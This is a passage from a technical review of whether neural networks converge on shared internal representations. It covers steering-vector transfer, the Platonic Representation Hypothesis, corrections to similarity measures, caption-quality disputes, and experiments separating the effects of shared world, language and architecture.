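A steering vector is a direction that changes a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the model's internal states. They usually find it by subtracting the average state on one set of texts from the average state on another. Chen and colleagues mapped steering vectors for different languages between the two Gemma models. For some languages, the mapped vectors worked about as well as the model's own vectors at making it answer in that language, but for others they hardly worked. They worked better for more common languages. Mapped vectors for instructions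 about the format of an answer were less effective.

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer have linearly related representations. In one test on the same two sizes of Gemma, they fitted a linear map between the feature dictionaries of two autoencoders, one for each model. The remaining error was about 114, much smaller than for random matrices.

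That error is probably no better than chance. Each dictionary has 16,384 features, and standard training gives every feature vector a length of 1. If that holds here, the smaller model's table of features has a size of √16,384 = 128, so the map leaves (114/128)², or 79%, of the squared size unexplained. Even if the tables were unrelated, the map would explain 3,584/16,384, or 22%, and leave 78%, because it can combine 3,584 columns to fit columns with 16,384 entries. The random matrices presumably had larger errors because their entries were larger. A chance result would be unsurprising because the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary and the test did not match them up first.

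The steering results are better evidence. Bello and colleagues found a direction that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. They mapped it from the smaller model to the larger one, and also did the reverse. Both times, the mapped direction had about the same effect as one found in the receiving model itself. They tested 15 responses at each steering strength.

They also report that the larger model's answers to multiple-choice questions with mapped vectors correlated strongly with its answers under its own vectors. This correlation would be high even if neither vector had much effect on the answers, because the same model answers the same questions in both cases. Comparing how much each vector changed the answers would be a better test.

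*VERS* (2026) extends steering to much larger models by mapping a direction from Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. The direction reduces expressions of doubt in a model's written reasoning. At every size tested, the mapped direction shortened the reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt. The researchers tuned the steering strength separately for each model. All the models belong to one family, and outsiders cannot check how closely their training data match.

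Reading the larger models' states was less successful. *VERS* uses one network to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. The rebuilt states kept 63% of the variation in the originals for the 1.7-billion-parameter model the networks were designed for, but only 33 to 39% for the 8- and 30-billion-parameter models. The descriptions for these larger models also contained little that was specific to the larger model.

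Steering is an easier test because the mapping has to preserve only one direction out of the thousands in a large model's vectors. A small model can share that direction with a model more than a hundred times its size, even if the small model has no counterpart for most of what the larger one represents.

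## The argument that capable models converge on one representation

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". Models trained on the same text have an obvious reason to represent it alike, but the hypothesis also covers capable models that learn from different data, even different kinds of data such as text and images. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who know the world only by the shadows it casts on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows cast by the events they record.

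The hypothesis is that all networks that perform well represent the world in much the same way, and that this common representation reflects the real probabilities of events. The first claim could be true without the second if all the networks distorted those probabilities in the same way.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks from a standard suite had more similar representations. They then gave captions from Wikipedia to language models and the matching images to vision models. For each image, they measured the share of its nearest neighbours in the vision model whose captions were also nearest to its own caption in the language model. Language models that predicted web text better overlapped more with vision models on this measure. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap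 is noise or a real difference.

### Why convergence might happen

Huh and colleagues argue that training on more tasks leaves fewer workable representations, that larger models are more likely to reach the best one, and that training favours simple solutions.

A representation can separate cats from dogs while leaving out most of what is in a photograph, so many different representations will work. Far fewer will also support counting the animals, naming their breeds and judging how far away they are. Predicting text likewise involves many tasks, because the next token can depend on grammar, arithmetic or geography.

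But the solutions in a smaller set are not necessarily more similar to each other. If x² must be at most 1, x can be any number from −1 to 1, and two solutions picked at random differ by 0.67 on average. If x² must equal 1, x can only be −1 or 1, and two solutions picked at random differ by 1 on average.

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) found lasting differences between the representations of small networks that classify images of handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair went through two stages of training in opposite orders, then trained further. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their representations still depended on the order of the stages. The difference was no smaller in five pairs that trained for 50,000 updates.

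Huh and colleagues could reply that recognising digits is one easy task, and that under their argument easy tasks should have many solutions. The experiment shows that models can be equally accurate without having similar representations. To test the premise, researchers would have to add tasks and see whether the effect of training order shrinks.

According to the argument from size, one representation may be best for the training objective. A small network may be unable to produce it, so two small networks may learn different approximations. A larger network can compute more functions, so it is more likely to be able to produce the best representation.

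This argument assumes there is a single best representation. The loss depends only on a model's output, so every internal arrangement that gives the best output is equally good. A larger network has more such arrangements. In the compass example, two models could predict almost perfectly even though no linear map matched their final vectors. Huh and colleagues accept that models can fit the same data with different representations, and rely on simplicity to narrow the possibilities.

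Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data even when the training objective doesn't explicitly favor them. Huh and colleagues argue that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. A large network could represent a dog in many complicated ways, but if they are right, training would usually find one of the simplest.

Simplicity, however, depends on a network's design and training. A function that a transformer can compute in one layer might take many steps in another architecture. Networks of similar design could therefore converge on a representation because it is simple for them to compute, rather than because it fits the world. The comparison of vision and language models does not rule this out, since most models of both kinds are transformers.

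Evidence from models trained with different random seeds is mixed. In the experiments by Bali and colleagues, an optimiser that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step made attention heads more reproducible, as expected if a preference for simple solutions promotes agreement. But heads in the middle layers were less reproducible in deeper models, which does not fit the idea that this preference becomes strong enough to make models agree as they grow.

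### An idealised world in which models must converge

Huh and colleagues also describe a simplified world in which convergence follows from the mathematics. The world is a sequence of discrete events. Each event has exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events share either. A network sees two observations and has to judge whether they occurred close together in time or come from unrelated times, a method known as contrastive learning. It gives each observation a vector, and the dot product of two vectors determines its answer. For the best possible network,

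f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

P(a, b) is the probability that two nearby observations are a and b, and c is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance.

Suppose lightning and thunder each make up 2% of events. If they were unrelated, lightning would come first and thunder second in 0.04% of nearby pairs. If the true figure is 1%, they occur together 25 times as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is ln 25, or 3.22.

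Images and sentences record the same events, so a picture of lightning and a picture of thunderclouds would have the same PMI as the sentences describing them. A vision model and a language model would therefore learn the same table of dot products, apart from the constant. Once we subtract each model's average vector from its vectors, the two sets are identical except for a rotation, and both CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap equal 1.

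The proof assumes unlimited data, perfect training, and co-occurrence probabilities regular enough for vectors with these dot products to exist. It applies to contrastive learning, but base language models learn to predict the next token. Huh and colleagues point to other work in which predictive training also captured co-occurrence.

The least realistic assumption is that each event has its own image and its own sentence. Suppose people use the word "flash" both for lightning and for camera flashes, which also make up 2% of events but are unrelated to thunder. "Flash" then covers 4% of events, and it precedes thunder in 1.04% of nearby pairs, which is 13 times the chance rate.

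| Observation | PMI with thunder |
|---|---|
| Picture of lightning | 3.22 |
| Picture of a camera flash | 0 |
| The word "flash" | 2.56 |

The language model has one vector where the vision model has two, and no amount of training on the word alone would separate them.

Huh and colleagues discuss this limit, noting that a photograph can hardly convey a belief in free speech and a description may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse. They suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the similarity between two models is capped by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions made the representations of language and vision models more similar. They also found that colours have roughly the same arrangement in human perception, in vectors from language models, and in vectors based on co-occurrence in images.

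*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across kinds of data but finds the Platonic reading unmotivated. It objects that events and their probabilities are not representations, so a model's representation could not converge to them. The table of PMI values partly answers this objection, since it specifies which vectors should be close together. But those values are based on how often observations occur together, which depends on what people chose to photograph or write down.

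### The evidence after the null correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of images and captions with their null correction, which removes the effects of model width and depth on similarity scores. They used the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, and paired each of 12 language models from three families with each of 17 vision models, giving 204 pairs. For each similarity measure, they calculated the correlation between the score and the language models' capability ranking.

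| Measure | Correlation with capability, uncorrected | Correlation with capability, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Model size largely explained the trend in CKA, but not the trend in neighbour overlap. A version of CKA that depends on the exact distances between close neighbours showed no similarity after correction. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near one another but not on how far apart they are. They found the same contrast when comparing representations of videos and captions, although small video models had little overlap with any language model.

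With only 12 language models, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with anything from no trend to a strong one. The result removes the support CKA seemed to give the hypothesis, but it does not show that the overall arrangement of inputs has stopped converging.

You and colleagues point out that CKA differs from nearest-neighbour overlap in two ways. It covers all the inputs rather than only close ones, and it depends on numerical similarities rather than only on which inputs are related. To find out which difference matters, they tested the same 204 pairs with their spanning-tree measure, which covers all the inputs but ignores distances.

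After correction, all 204 pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. The spanning-tree scores and neighbour overlap ranked the pairs in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. conclude that convergence extends to the global structure of relations between inputs.

The measures agree partly by construction, because at least 512 of the 1,023 links in each tree join an input to its nearest neighbour. Counting only the remaining links would test global structure more strictly.

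Next, You and colleagues also required the lengths of shared links to match, more closely for smaller values of τ. The table shows how much of the original score remained.

| τ | Nearest-neighbour overlap | Spanning-tree overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores have to fall as the requirement gets stricter, so the trend with model size is more informative. The increase with size also flattened for both measures, which means larger models did not agree more closely on distances. The same happened with videos and captions.

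The percentages also suggest roughly how much the distances differ. If the lengths of shared links differed by about 17% on average, with small differences more common than large ones, we would expect about 85%, 37% and 6% to remain. Two models thus seem to agree approximately on the distance between related inputs. Whether 17% is a small difference depends on how much distances vary within each model. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, most distances can be nearly the same, in which case approximate agreement would mean little.

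### More images or better captions

Neighbour overlap has therefore become the main evidence for convergence across kinds of data, but two studies from 2026 disagree about whether it still increases with capability. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the usual test is too coarse. In a collection of 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and some qualify only because the collection contains nothing closer. The ten nearest among 15 million are less than a millionth of the collection.

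Enlarging the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items reduced the overlap between a vision model, DINOv2, and a language model from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance. But pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so the size of the collection alone does not explain the drop.

In Koepke and colleagues' illustration, a vision model matches a car with pictures of cars in the same pose, while a language model matches it with captions about the same make. Both sets of neighbours are reasonable, but they differ. When the comparison always used the closest 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed about the same as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They add that Gröger and colleagues' "local" result is also coarse, because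 it used ten neighbours among 1,024.

A test with photographs from 1,000 categories supports this. Measured by CKA, the similarity between vision and language models was 83 to 92% of the similarity between two vision models. Measured by RSA, which compares the full order of distances, it was only 51 to 58%. Longer captions reduced the gap until they reached about 100 to 250 words, and made little difference after that.

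Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the original trend. They tested 55 models on the original 1,024 images, fitted a line to the older models, and used it to predict the overlap of models stronger than any in the original study. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the predictions were worse than guessing the newer models' average. The newer models' overlap had levelled off, even when only base models were counted, so post-training does not explain it.

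The trend partly continued when capability was measured by predictions on Wikipedia text or by a test of common sense. The old trend line accounted for 49% of the variation among newer models on the first measure and 30% on the second. Overlap with vision models may therefore depend more on how well a model predicts text than on how well it reasons. But the trend did not continue on either measure when overlap was calculated with corrected CKA or RSA.

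*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) instead attributes this to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often barely describe how an image looks. The study compared 21 language models with a newer vision model, DINOv3, on several collections, and correlated the overlap with the language models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Captions | Correlation between overlap and MMLU score |
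|---|---|
| Long descriptions written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
| The same descriptions cut to about 10% of their length | 0.59 |
| Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| Short synthetic captions (CC3M) | 0.26 |

The shortened descriptions did nearly as well as the full ones, so length does not seem to be the reason. The study suggests that captions work better when they are clean and describe what is visible. The correlation with a science test was 0.73 on the long descriptions, but there was no clear correlation with a mathematics test, which has less to do with anything a vision model could learn.

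The two studies differ in more than their captions.

| | Koepke and colleagues | *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* |
|---|---|---|
| Language models in the trend | 55 | 21 |
| Main vision model | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
| Size of collection | 1,024 to 15 million | At most 1,024 |
| Captions in the trend | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, synthetic and detailed human captions |
| Test of the trend | Does a line fitted to older models predict newer ones? | Do overlap and capability correlate across all the models? |

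The last difference alone can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a test, and their overlaps are 0.100, 0.140, 0.150 and 0.155. The correlation between score and overlap is 0.91. But a line through the two weakest models predicts an overlap of 0.22 for the strongest, far above its actual 0.155. A correlation across old and new models can be high even if overlap has nearly stopped rising among the newest.

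The effect of captions is also uncertain. If the 21 models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.32 to 0.85 for a correlation of 0.66, and from about 0.04 to 0.74 for a correlation of 0.46. Models from the same family are not independent, so the true intervals are probably wider. The ranking of the four sets of captions is plausible, but the difference between Wikipedia and the detailed descriptions could be chance.

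Better captioning does not resolve the objection about detail either, because no collection in the second study had more than 1,024 items. The study did find overlap above 0.3 on clean captions. This was higher than for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, but well below the overlap of about 0.5 between models of the same kind.

The measured similarity depends on the images as well as the captions. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, ranked the 1,024 Wikipedia images by how much four vision models disagreed about them. Similarity between vision and language models was up to twice as high for images on which the vision models agreed as for the others. Leaving out the quarter of images with the most disagreement raised the score for every pair of models they tested. A collection of clear photographs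 could therefore show more convergence than a collection of ambiguous ones, even with equally good captions.

To settle the dispute, researchers could write clean, detailed captions for a million images and test the same old and new language models on them. They would fit a trend to the older models, use it to predict the newer models' overlap, and do this with both the ten nearest neighbours and the nearest 1%. If the newer models followed the trend on good captions but not on Wikipedia captions, poor captions would explain why they seemed to level off. If they followed it only for the nearest 1%, the convergence would be limited to broad categories. If they followed it with neither measure, the trend would have ended. Researchers could estimate how high the overlap could go by comparing pairs of models of the same kind.

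### A shared world, shared text or a shared design

Even clear convergence would not show what caused it. Models may have similar representations because their data describe the same world, because their training texts overlap or follow the same conventions, or because their developers use similar architectures and objectives. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the last possibility, noting that researchers copy successful designs and that the available hardware favours some designs over others.

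*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that models of this size cannot have completely independent training data, and leaves open how to separate the effects of shared data from those of a shared world. Comparing vision and language models helps, since pixels and words have no sequences in common. But both kinds of data reflect human interests, because people decide what to photograph and what to write about. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which covers 58 models in three modalities, reports that convergence runs toward language. It argues that models approach the structure that language gives to experience rather than a neutral structure of reality.

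#### Models that share no language

Models trained separately on different languages have much less text in common. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared small models from the Goldfish family, each trained on one language with its own vocabulary. They gave each pair of models the same sentences in translation and measured the CKA between their last layers. The average over 36 language pairs was 0.78, and it fell to 0.17 when the sentences were shuffled so that they no longer matched in meaning. Rescaling CKA so that the shuffled score counts as zero still leaves an average of about 0.73, so the width of the layers explains little of the similarity.

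Similarity rose steadily as the training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes per language, although the models trained on the two largest amounts were also larger. Five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups gave similar results.

Some of the similarity could still come from sentence length, or from numbers and names that stay the same in translation.

A second experiment is harder to explain this way. Zhou and colleagues used translated sentences to fit a rotation from the English model's vectors to the German model's. They then prompted the German model for a country's capital, but replaced its internal state with a rotated state from the English model, which was processing a prompt about a different country. In most cases the German model gave the English model's answer. This also worked for other languages. The models evidently store some facts in arrangements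 similar enough that a single rotation can map one model's onto the other's.

Models of related languages were more similar. The CKA was 0.82 between the English and German models and 0.64 between the Chinese and Arabic ones, and differences in syntax were the best single predictor of how similar two models were. Models that predicted text better were also more alike. If the world alone determined the representations, the distance between two languages should hardly matter once both models were good. But syntax may not fully explain the pattern, because speakers of related languages often live near one another and write about similar things.

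The study greatly reduces overlap in wording, but not in subject matter. Web pages in English and German cover the same wars, films and football matches, and some are translations of each other. All the Goldfish models also have the same kind of architecture and training objective.

#### Artificial languages

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, remove all overlap in wording. They generate 16-token sentences from a grammar with four levels of rules. Two artificial languages share the upper levels, which stand for meaning, but have different symbols and rules at the lower levels, which stand for vocabulary and surface grammar. A sentence and its translation therefore have the same upper structure but no tokens in common.

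Transformers trained separately on the two languages still developed similar neighbour relations, mainly in their middle layers. The more levels of the grammar the languages shared, the more similar the networks were. The architecture stayed the same, so it cannot explain why the degree of similarity varied.

The theory explains why the middle layers match. To predict the next token, an ideal program first infers the hidden structure from the tokens, then uses that structure to work out the possible next tokens. The beginning and end of this process depend on the language, but the middle concerns the shared structure. Doshi and colleagues worked out what a network following these steps would look like, and its pattern of similarity across layers resembled that of the trained networks.

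This is good evidence that a shared hidden structure can make models alike without any shared text. But the hidden structure in these experiments is much neater than the world, and both languages reflect it perfectly. In real texts, people leave things out, repeat errors and concentrate on what interests them.

#### Untrained networks

Some studies attribute much of the similarity to architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random parameters and 0.612 between trained ones. It concludes that training makes models less similar and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and the statistics of text. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three next-token models had a higher CKA with one another than with a model that reads text in both directions.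 Architecture predicted CKA better than developer or data source, but nearest-neighbour overlap did not separate the two architectures.

Even when untrained networks score high on similarity, their similarity after training may have a different cause. The predictions of the larger Pythia models agreed closely at first, then diverged and later became more similar again. Representations could likewise lose one kind of similarity and acquire another. The score for untrained networks also depends on the measure, and it was close to zero by the one in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*.

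#### Separating the explanations

With artificial languages, researchers could vary the three causes independently. The upper rules of the grammar would represent the world and the lower rules would represent the language, while the design would be the network's architecture and training objective. Researchers would train pairs of networks that share only one of these and compare them with a pair that shares none.

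| World | Language | Design | What similarity above the baseline would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | Different | This pair sets the baseline |
| Same | Different | Different | A shared world is enough |
| Different | Same | Different | Shared surface patterns are enough |
| Different | Different | Same | A shared design is enough |

The test sentences would all come from one world, each written in the language the network was trained on. The baseline is necessary because a sentence and its translation match piece by piece, and any two competent networks might detect this correspondence. Doshi and colleagues varied how much of the world the languages share but used one design, so their experiment covers only part of this table.

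Researchers could use news reports to test whether models develop similar representations because their training data covers the same subjects. They would train an English model and a Swahili model on reports of different events, then compare the two on translated sentences about events that neither had seen. A second English and Swahili pair would train on reports of the same events and take the same test. If the first pair were as similar as the second, overlap in subject matter could not be the main cause of the similarity. Replacing one transformer with a recurrent network would test the effect of architecture.

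Text and reality would still be hard to separate, because a language model learns about the world only through what people write. One way to separate them is to rewrite both sets of reports to include the same falsehood, for instance that thunder always comes before lightning. If both models then represented storms in that order, they would have converged on what their texts share, even though it is false. Similarity scores alone could not reveal this, because they compare the models only with each other. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related criticism that such measures cannot determine what a vector represents. They could not show, for example, whether it stands for lightning or for anything that people call a flash.
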